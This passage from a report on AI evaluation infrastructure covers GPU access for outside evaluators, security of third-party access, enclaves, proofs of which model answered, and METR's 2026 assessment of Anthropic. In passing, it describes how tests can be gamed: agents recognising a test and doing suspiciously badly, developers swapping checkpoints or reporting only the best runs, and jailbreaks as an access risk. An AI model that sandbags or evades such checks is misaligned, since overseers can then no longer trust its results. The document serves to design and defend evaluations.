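UKRI also limits how quickly a project may use its hours. If UKRI spread 1.4 million hours evenly over six months, the evaluators would get about 54,000 a week, too few for a run that uses 86,016 within a week. UKRI does not accept requests to delay a project's start significantly, and it can pause users when the machine is needed for urgent national work.

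None of these limits is technical. BriCS already reserves a small pool of nodes for interactive work, and it could reserve a larger one for a test. But BriCS's *Resource management* prioritizes fast access to small amounts of computing over keeping the whole machine busy, so a request for a tenth of Isambard-AI for a week would need special approval.

### Europe, California and charitable clusters

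The European Union's AI factories are centres that combine a supercomputer with support for companies and researchers who use AI. California Compute lists 15 of them by 2026. Some of their supercomputers are easily large enough for the worked test. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

Evaluators would have to apply through a science programme and present their test as scientific research into what AI agents can do. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) supports scientific uses of AI, with a focus on ethical AI and on large general-purpose models. It set six application deadlines in 2026, roughly two months apart, so missing one would delay the review of an application by about two months.

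CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, cannot host anything yet. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* (2025) calls for a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law depends on a budget appropriation. In May 2026, California Compute reported that the legislature had not yet provided any money. On 1 December, the consortium was still preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

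According to California Compute, CalCompute must own and host its platform, preferably within the University of California, and employ experts to run it and train its users. A host for the worked test would need both the platform and the staff. Evaluators could still ask the consortium to include reserved blocks and isolation for agents in the design, which would be easier than changing the rules once the cluster is built.

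Charitable clusters are smaller. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lends a cluster to AI safety researchers. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* described 256 A100 chips in 2025, with a team to support users. At the chips' top speeds, the whole cluster would take more than six weeks to do the worked test's one week of computing. At that time, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, whose funding decisions therefore largely determined who could apply.

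Researchers have used the CAIS cluster for evaluations, including a test of whether AI systems act ethically in complex environments. Such studies need GPUs mainly to run existing models, but a test of AI research ability also needs them for the agents' training jobs.

| Programme | Enough GPUs in one place? | Main obstacle for the worked test |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Yes, but only on Vista | One project would take most of the machine, after a wait of up to four months |
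| UK AI Research Resource | Yes, on Isambard-AI | Jobs end after 24 hours, and the only suitable call has closed |
| European AI factories | Yes, on the largest machines | Applications compete as science projects, with deadlines two months apart |
| CalCompute | No, it does not exist yet | No appropriation by May 2026 |
| CAIS cluster | No | Half the number of GPUs, and older ones |

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

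Large open-weight models are also expensive to use, and researchers have found a good way to share them. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a node of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. A laboratory studying this model would have to reserve two nodes, even if it used them for only a few minutes an hour.

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps such models loaded so that many researchers can use the same copy. A researcher sends NDIF a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change while the model processes a text. NDIF runs the program with the model and returns the values. Ten laboratories can then share two nodes instead of reserving two each. According to NSF, NDIF uses the DeltaAI cluster through NAIRR.

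Sharing a machine works well when each request is short and nobody needs the whole machine, since a laboratory can then wait a minute for its turn without damaging the experiment. The agents in the worked test, however, keep every GPU busy for a week, so a second evaluator could not use the same nodes without taking computing time away from them.

NDIF does not offer closed models, because their developers have not released the parameters. It also lacks the tools and sandbox that an agent needs, and a cluster where agents can train their own models. Evaluators could still use it to follow up on a test. If an agent built on an open model did suspiciously badly, they could look for internal signs that the model had recognised the test.

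### Facilities, funds and credits meant for evaluators

All of these programmes serve researchers in general. A few proposals are specifically for evaluation, but they are either smaller than the worked test requires or vague about size.

Open Philanthropy made the most detailed offer in its 2025 call. It expected to give grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years in three areas, one of which was better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators. The largest grant would not quite cover one complete evaluation. The infrastructure described in the call was mostly software and guidance, such as realistic sandboxes for agents and standards for reporting test conditions. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to start a new organisation, and Open Philanthropy's staff made the decisions.

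In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced the AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists committed more than $10 million to the fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, was to run it with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. The original sum would pay for the GPUs in about 33 runs of the worked test, or for fewer than two complete evaluations.

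Governments have done the most for their own evaluators. When the British government set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. University groups and nonprofits have to use the ordinary routes. UKRI could extend priority access to outside evaluators by setting aside a share of the hours in each call for them. A fifth of the 8 million hours in the 2026 call would cover one complete evaluation.

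The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds where researchers could try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. The plan gave no budget and did not specify how researchers would get access, so it is unclear whether such a testbed could host experiments by AI agents that need 512 GPUs.

Companies provide much of the computing behind public AI research tests. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build agents, ran on computing from Nvidia and the start-up Daytona, with API credits from Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, used computing from the cloud company Modal and credits from two other organisations. For PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues received credits from Modal and support from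 the company Thoughtful, the German government and Coefficient Giving. The acknowledgements for the three tests list no national computing programme.

These gifts arrive faster and with less paperwork than a public allocation, but each company decides whom to help. The donors also have a stake in AI research tests. Nvidia sells the chips that agents use, and *Singularity-Bench* received research awards from Google and Amazon, which both develop models. A common pool would weaken this influence. Companies would give GPU-hours or tokens to a body like the NAIRR Operations Center, and reviewers without ties to the donors would choose the projects. For that to work, NAIRR would have to let evaluators hide their proposals from the companies even when they ask for donated resources.

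### Sharing results

The cheapest way for evaluators to share computing is to reuse results that someone else has already paid for. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how often they pay to repeat the work instead. A developer pays for a set of tests, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, an auditor pays to test the same models again, and a journalist pays to check a few scores. Most of them publish only a final accuracy figure, which is of little use to the next group.

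The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation logs. It specifies how to record what someone tested and the method they used, and it comes with software that checks whether a log follows the format. Other software converts logs from popular evaluation tools, including Inspect, in one step. Dozens of contributors have put results in a public repository on Hugging Face.

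The coalition estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. The estimate is more plausible for training-in-the-loop tests, which those methods hardly shrink, than for other agent tests.

Sharing logs could make the worked test much more precise. Suppose three groups can each afford only one run per model. None of them can measure how much results vary by chance from its own runs. If they use exactly the same task, scaffold and hardware, they can combine their runs. With the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, this reduces the standard error of the difference between two models from 0.14 to 0.08.

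The logs would also contain the training experiments, with their settings and losses. Twelve runs of the worked test would produce almost 19,000 of these experiments. Someone could turn them into a library of recorded experiments like the one in ComputeWise without buying more GPU time. The library in NAS-Bench-101 took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's AI chips to build.

The usefulness of such a library depends on how complete its records are. Each log has to include the software versions as well as the model, scaffold and token budget, because a software update can change a result, as it did in ComputeWise. A host could require users to deposit complete logs in return for free computing, much as NAIRR already requires its users to publish their products.

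Sharing has two drawbacks. Developers can train future models on published tasks and transcripts, so the evaluators would have to hold back some material. Shared logs also cover only the model version that was tested, so somebody has to pay for new runs when the developer releases another.

### Would a dedicated cluster be worth it?

Because public programmes cannot promise 512 GPUs at short notice, evaluators might prefer a cluster of their own. Reserving 512 GPUs for a year would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost $15.7 million at $3.49 per GPU-hour, before staff. The cluster could complete 52 runs of the worked test a year, or three complete evaluations. Five organisations sharing the cost equally would each pay $3.1 million, more than a third of METR's total spending in 2025.

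A dedicated cluster would mostly solve the problem of slow queues. When a developer offered access to a new model, the evaluators could start within days. Between tests, academics could use the GPUs for short jobs if they accepted that the operators would stop these when a model arrived. UKRI already reserves a similar right on Isambard-AI. The GPUs would then be idle less often, although the academics would have to save their work frequently.

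Evaluators could use the cluster to test released models and open ones without any special agreement. It would not give them access to closed models, and sceptics can reasonably question the value of hundreds of GPUs if a developer can refuse to open its API. But with a cluster ready, developers could no longer refuse early access on the grounds that outsiders would be unable to use it.

In future, evaluators might be able to test a closed model without trusting its developer or receiving a copy. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for research on ways to do this, such as secure hardware that can prove which model was tested. It expected these methods to need significant breakthroughs. Open questions included what hardware trillion-parameter models would need and how to verify a model that uses outside tools, as the agents in the worked test do all week.

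Ageing hardware is a weaker objection. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, the chip it replaced, so a cluster of 512 A100s could train a final model of only about 8 billion parameters in the worked test instead of 15 billion. Evaluators can avoid being stuck with old chips by renting for a year or two. Keeping the same machine for longer, however, makes it easier to compare agents from different years. But tests that involve programming the GPUs directly would soon stop reflecting what developers do on newer chips.

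Security is harder, because a site where several evaluators keep private tasks and transcripts of unreleased models would attract spies as well as ordinary criminals, and one break-in could ruin many tests at once. Public programmes have no single standard of protection. NAIRR, for example, leaves security to each provider, and the level varies.

The harm an intruder could do depends on what the evaluators store on the shared cluster. If the agents start from a public pretraining recipe, an intruder could steal the scoring text and the transcripts, which would be damaging but not disastrous. A developer's private recipe is far more valuable, so no sensible developer would put it on a cluster shared with universities and rival companies' evaluators. Outsiders who want to test agents on a private recipe will almost certainly have to use the developer's own computers.

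## How to run an outsider's test on the developer's computers

A frontier developer already has almost everything the worked test needs. It has clusters much larger than 64 nodes, with engineers on call to repair them. The unreleased model runs on those clusters, so evaluators do not have to fit their work into a few days of API access. Agents can also use the private recipe, the training data and the records of past experiments without any of it leaving the company.

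The drawback is that the company under test then owns the machines, employs the people who maintain them and stores the evidence. It may want a low score, which may keep a model below a threshold that would bring new duties, as in Anthropic's policy, or a high score, which may impress customers and investors. Readers therefore cannot correct hosted results by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

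### Three ways to divide the work

| | Developer runs the outsider's test | Outsider runs the test on site | Outsider checks the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the task | Outsider | Outsider | Developer |
| Who runs it | Developer | Outsider | Developer |
| Who sees the logs | Developer, which passes some or all to the outsider | Both | Developer, which passes some or all to the outsider |
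| Main weakness | The outsider cannot see how the developer ran the test | The outsider needs deep access to internal systems | The developer chooses what to test |

If the developer runs the outsider's test, the evaluators hand over the task, the scaffold and the scoring rules, and the developer's engineers start the agents. This takes little of the evaluators' time, and no outsider has to see the developer's private recipe. But the evaluators cannot tell whether an engineer restarted a bad run or fixed an agent's mistake. The developer also keeps a copy of the task, which may end up in the training data of a later model.

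Evaluators who run the test on site can watch a failure as it happens and question the engineers about it. For the worked test, they would need accounts on the cluster and several people for at least a week. The developer would still administer the machines and could change things without the evaluators seeing. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements in 2026 to assess developers from the inside, so this kind of access is now plausible.

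Checking the developer's own test requires the least extra compute because the company would have used the GPUs anyway. The task may also be more realistic than one an outsider could write. However, an outsider who finds no mistakes in that test still learns nothing about a harder one that the company decided not to run.

For the worked test, it would probably work best for the developer to do most of the twelve runs and for evaluators to do two or three on site. The evaluators' runs would be chosen at random after the developer has committed to a schedule. If their results were very different from the developer's, the developer's runs would be suspect.

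### Security risks for the developer

Developers have good reasons to worry about outsiders on their clusters. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the work, which draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. It uses three levels of access:

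- AL1, or black-box access: evaluators send prompts, see the model's output and receive basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access: they also see some internal information, such as the probability of each output token, and may be able to fine-tune the model.
- AL3, or white-box access: they can examine everything, including the weights (the model's parameters), the design, the training data and the company's own findings.

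The RUSI report covers seven kinds of risk. Someone with access could steal the model, learn enough to build a similar one (capability reconstruction), tamper with it, or get around its safeguards (a jailbreak). Evaluators could leak something by accident, an attacker could steal their login details, and an account could stay open after the test (access persistence). In February 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

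Hurel and colleagues then rate each risk as low, medium or high for each type of access. The table applies their ratings to the worked test.

| What the worked test needs | Risks rated high | Safeguards in the RUSI report |
|---|---|---|
| Control of 64 nodes | Stolen login details, access persistence | Hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically |
| The private recipe and data | Capability reconstruction, accidental leaks | Approval for each item on a need-to-know basis, tools that block data from leaving |
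| Prompts to the unreleased model | Jailbreaks | Limited time for testing, agreements on how to disclose flaws |
| Tools for the agents | Access persistence | Checks that every account has closed |

The experts considered access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. But the worked test does not need the kind they thought most dangerous, permission to change the unreleased model's weights, because agents change only the models they train during the week.

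Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and consider only harm that people cause or make worse. In the worked test, the users with shell access to 512 GPUs are AI agents, so the developer would have to isolate the nodes, as the host of a shared cluster would, even if it fully trusted the evaluators.

### Evaluators have secrets too

Several safeguards in RUSI's report protect the model by letting the developer watch what the evaluators do, which also exposes the test to the developer. For example, the report recommends logging and reviewing the evaluators' sessions and looking for suspicious patterns in their prompts.

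Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside testing overlook this problem. They define it with four sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem if

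> P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. In the worked test, the evaluators need to see the recipe to check for cheating, and the developer needs to see enough of the evaluators' work to know that they are following the rules. Watching them closely could reveal the scoring text.

A developer that knows the test method but not the questions cannot train on them, but it can still raise the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software recognised official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need to detect the test.

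Some developers promise certain customers not to store their prompts, but outsiders cannot verify this. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

Openness also lets other researchers judge a test better and lets a developer help evaluators get more out of its model. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, the company concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators' quality, and that developers could share more information without seeing the test. For the worked test, a reasonable compromise is to hide only the scoring text and be open about the task and the scaffold, which the developer's engineers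 need to understand anyway.

A neutral intermediary who sees everything could also settle the conflict, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust.

### The procedure for the worked test

These steps assume that evaluators run at least some of the test on site.

1. Agree the scope and the computing power in writing. The contract should name the model, the 64 nodes, the network between them, the 168 hours and the token budget, and say what happens to the clock when a node fails. Otherwise a developer with an urgent training job may take nodes back or supply slower ones. Slow nodes would show up in the first twelve hours, when the agents reproduce the original recipe, because the company's records show how long that should take.

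2. Fix the measure and the stopping rule before the first run. The measure is loss per byte on private text, converted into saved compute, and a run ends after 168 hours with whatever the agents have saved. Without a rule, the company could extend a promising run or write off a poor one as a hardware failure. Suppose it made three attempts and reported only the best. With the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, a model that really saves compute by a factor of 1.2 would appear to save it by a factor of almost 1.3. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the reported results with the cluster's own list of jobs.

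3. Keep the scoring text secret from the developer. The evaluators choose the text and give the company only its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single letter. The company can use the hash afterwards to confirm that nobody swapped the text. The evaluators should also collect similar text written after the run ends. If the agents' model does much better on the secret text than on the new text, the secret text has probably leaked into the training data.

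4. Confirm which model and settings the agents use. A company could connect a weaker checkpoint, or set the model to reason less than it does for staff. To look for this, the evaluators can send the model short problems at random times during the week and compare its scores with those of the version that staff use. They would notice a large difference but could miss a small one.

5. Make sure that the agent can do its best. The choice of scaffold greatly affected scores in PostTrainBench, so a developer that wanted a low score would only have to supply a poor one. The evaluators should ask for the scaffold that the company's researchers use, rehearse with it, and read the transcripts for broken tools, refusals and signs that the agent recognised the test. They should be suspicious if the agent fails at jobs that it does for the company every day.

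6. Keep complete logs. These include every prompt and reply, every training job, every checkpoint's hash and every time a person intervened. An engineer who repairs a node might also correct the agent's code and forget to mention it. The evaluators can ask for logs in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and receive the latest hash every hour. If somebody later deletes or changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. They can also check that the logged jobs and idle time add up to 86,016 GPU-hours.

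7. Repeat some of the work. The evaluators choose which parts, and the developer should not know the choice in advance. Repeating ten small experiments costs about $840 at $3.49 per GPU-hour, and training the final model again costs about $64,000. If the loss differs by more than chance can explain, something that affected the original run is missing from the logs. To measure how consistent the agents are, the evaluators still need complete runs at $300,000 each.

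8. Agree what the evaluators may publish before anybody knows the result. The contract should list the kinds of information that the developer may remove, such as details of the recipe, and set a deadline for its objections. A company that dislikes the result may otherwise delay the report or remove the score as a trade secret. The evaluators can announce the test publicly before it starts, so that people will ask questions if no report appears.

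Several of these checks rely on records from the developer's own systems. A determined company could falsify all these records consistently, but it would need the help of several employees, any of whom might reveal it. The procedure is better at catching mistakes, careless work and selective reporting.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, could make the third step much safer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the computer's owner cannot read. It also computes a hash of the enclave's software and signs it with another secret key, which the manufacturer built in. Before sending any data, each user checks the signed hash to confirm that the enclave contains the agreed software. The protection can fail if the software has a flaw, the keys leak, or the manufacturer and the computer's owner conspire.

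*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with one H100. The questions, which no model had processed before, came from the private part of AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Many of the researchers work for Google, but AVERI, an independent institute, encrypted the questions and judged the answers.

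In the proposed procedure, one side starts the enclave and both sides check its software. Each side then uploads its code and its secret, which is either the model or the questions. The two sides review each other's code, parts of which may be blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test. The side that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

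The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting Google's software to use only open functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own service also verified the enclave's signature. Even so, the pilot was a big advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used GPT-2 and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the hardware does.

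The same approach would suit the last stage of the worked test. The final 15-billion-parameter model takes up about 30 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100. The developer would load the model, the evaluators would load their scoring text, and the enclave would release only the loss, so neither side would see what the other had loaded. The evaluators could also use the method in *Attestable Audits* (2025), in which the enclave signs a record that ties a hash of the model to each prompt and answer.

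### Enclaves for training

Running the whole week inside enclaves would be much harder, because both sides have to approve code before the enclave runs it and the agents write new code for hundreds of experiments. The two sides would instead have to approve a sandbox in advance and let the agents run anything inside it.

Enclaves also slow training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the effect on a node with eight B200s, a newer chip than the H200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor. Training took 11 to 13 per cent longer in 16-bit arithmetic and 24 per cent longer in one test with 8-bit arithmetic, because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. The calculations themselves were no slower. A 13 per cent slowdown would add about $17,000 to the GPU cost of the worked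 test's small experiments, which each fit on one node.

The confirmation runs and the final run need several nodes. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case, but they explain why it is harder. In a normal cluster, the network card reads data directly from a GPU's memory. The enclave mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPU and an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

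By a rough calculation, the encrypted channel might slow the final run only a little, or by nearly 40 per cent. If the 64 nodes share the work in a standard way, each GPU sends about 7.4 gigabytes of corrections to other nodes in every training step. That takes 0.15 seconds over a typical direct connection of 50 gigabytes a second, but at least 0.74 seconds over the encrypted channel. With four million tokens per step, the calculations take about 1.8 seconds. Good software can do some of the sending during these calculations, which would reduce the slowdown.

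The enclave mode also disables the tools that show which parts of GPU code are slow. Without them, an agent would find it harder to speed up the training code.

No published trial has shown that an enclave can protect a training run across many nodes. Trask and colleagues list many-node clusters as their next milestone, and newer hardware may restore the direct connection. For now, evaluators could use enclaves for scoring and perhaps the small experiments, but would have to rely on logs and repeated runs for the rest.

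### Proof of which model answered

In the fourth step, the evaluators need to know which model the agents are running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove this mathematically. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, and can then attach a proof to each answer. Anyone can use the proof to check, without seeing the weights, that the committed weights produced the answer.

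Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

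The worked test would involve far longer texts. If the agents used as many tokens per training job as Athanor's did, they would add about 94 million new tokens in a week and reread about 14 billion. At FlashProve's speed, proving only the new tokens would cost about $800 in GPU time. Proving every answer from scratch, including the text the agents reread, would cost about $125,000. Both costs assume a model of Maverick's size and the same proving speed on very long texts. Nobody has demonstrated that speed on texts that long.

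Evaluators could reduce the number of proofs needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers, after all the answers have arrived. If the developer used a different model for a share f of the answers, a sample of n answers would include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching a developer that swapped the model for 5 per cent of the answers, and a 63 per cent chance if it did so for 1 per cent.

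FlashProve is not ready for this. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, explains that FlashProve uses a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and replaces its calculations with whole-number arithmetic. A developer's normal service works differently, so the proof would apply to a closely related model, not the one that staff use. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also warns that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the program may not match exactly.

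*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers from an unmodified service. It is also meant to confirm the hidden instructions and how much the model was allowed to reason, two of the settings that evaluators want to check in the worked test. So far, Song has tested it only on small open models, and part of the argument that it keeps the weights secret is incomplete.

Other methods use fewer resources but are less suited to closed models. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in the paper's tests, but the checker needs a copy of the model, so for a closed model the checker would have to be a trusted intermediary or an enclave. *Sable*'s proofs can be checked without a copy, but about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and the agents in the worked test might make more requests than that in a week.

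These methods prove only which model wrote the answers, not that the scaffold was good, that nobody helped the agent or that the training jobs ran as reported. Evaluators would also have to confirm that the published fingerprint belongs to the model the company's staff use, for example by asking for proofs of some answers it gave in their daily work.

### What the test costs the developer

For a large developer, the worked test would delay research by less than an hour per run. Anthropic spends roughly $100 million a day on computing. If a tenth of that pays for experiments, which is only a guess, its researchers use about $70 million of computing a week, and one run of the worked test would take 0.4 per cent of it. The delay also depends on how strongly research relies on computing power, so the table shows the delay if the pace of research is proportional to computing power and if it is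 proportional to the square root of computing power, as in Cotra's example. The table also includes a smaller developer with 5,000 GPUs for research.

| | Delay if pace is proportional to compute | Delay if pace follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, one run | 43 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Large developer, twelve runs in one week | 8.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Smaller developer, one run | 17 hours | 9 hours |
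| Smaller developer, twelve runs in twelve weeks | 8.6 days | 4.4 days |

These averages leave out some of the burden on the developer. It would have to take the 64 nodes from particular teams, and one team might lose a week of computing just before an important deadline. The developer's researchers would also have to explain the recipe to the evaluators, check what the evaluators are allowed to see, and review the report. A month of work by two researchers would cost about $67,000 at the rate used in the earlier budget, and a company racing its competitors may miss the researchers' time more than the GPUs.

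The developer might also gain from the test, because it can keep the agents' improvements if they work on its private recipe. In a $240 million frontier training run, saving 1 per cent of the compute would be worth $2.4 million, eight times the price of one run of the worked test. The improvement might not work at that scale, or the developer's own researchers might have found it anyway. But a developer that already gives its agents this kind of work would lose very little by letting outsiders set the rules for one week of it.

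## How independent the inside assessments of 2026 were

No evaluator has published a test like the worked one, but in 2026 several got inside AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and in November OpenAI agreed to host four outside organisations. Their terms show what developers currently allow. Five questions help to judge how independent such an assessment is:

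- Who chose the questions? Evaluators who may study only one topic cannot report problems elsewhere, however free they are to criticise what they see.
- What did they see? Records that a company selects are weaker evidence than records the evaluators can search for themselves.
- Who paid? Free tokens and computing can make an evaluator dependent, as money can.
- Who could remove text from the report, and for what reasons?
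- Did the evaluators disclose these limits? Readers can allow for missing evidence only if they know that it is missing.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they put in the effort of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their effort came to roughly 27 person-weeks, about half the engineering time budgeted for the worked test.

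*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Besides the interviews, the list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR calls this access unprecedented.

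METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved shared this judgement. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

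| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year if its pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, but only about five extra weeks if it was 1.1 times. The choice of analysis therefore matters more than the interval in the first row suggests, since that interval does not cover the other choices METR could have made. METR says the figure may be lower with all developers' models because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than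 its competitors do.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this evidence may not apply to more complex work.

Inside access changed the estimate. Mowshowitz explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and that the trend otherwise stayed the same. Scores from newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the documentation for one of its Haiku models.

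METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* extends that rule to all of METR's risk assessments. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR could have bought tokens elsewhere, but only Anthropic could provide the records, and only Anthropic can decide whether to provide them again. Evaluators working inside a company therefore still depend on it in the way Chan described for outside testing.

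There is some evidence against bias in the result. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find the substantial acceleration it reported. Anthropic had reasons to want either result, since its policy attaches duties to a doubling but the company was also about to sell shares to the public.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, before AI's share grew.

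Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, because ideas are of little use until somebody has tested them. Some of the resulting progress then comes from the additional experiments. Tadepalli borrows a model in which

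> software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI triples the amount of research labour and the company triples its R&D compute in response, progress also triples. The labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, and the compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain. Applying this to METR's 80 per cent would attribute 44 per cent to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

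Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is an indirect cause of the progress that compute produced. METR's confidence about training compute does not resolve the disagreement, because Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic's researchers had for experiments over the period, and how much they would have had without AI. Company records can provide only the first figure.

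### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted text. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a list of the ways AI speeds up research, with measurements of how well each works, would help every competitor, and helping them go faster could increase the danger that METR was there to assess. But Anthropic could give the same explanation for information it wanted to hide for purely commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart.

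The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can examine the AECI estimates and argue about the choice of analysis, but they cannot examine the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Those reasons are redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full text. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding for now.

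METR disclosed the gaps as far as it could. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to put it all together. Full publication might therefore not have settled how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but other researchers could have interpreted the evidence themselves.

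Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He suggests the US Congress should want to see the full version and supports a journalist's proposal to obtain it by subpoena.

### Whether METR tested agents itself

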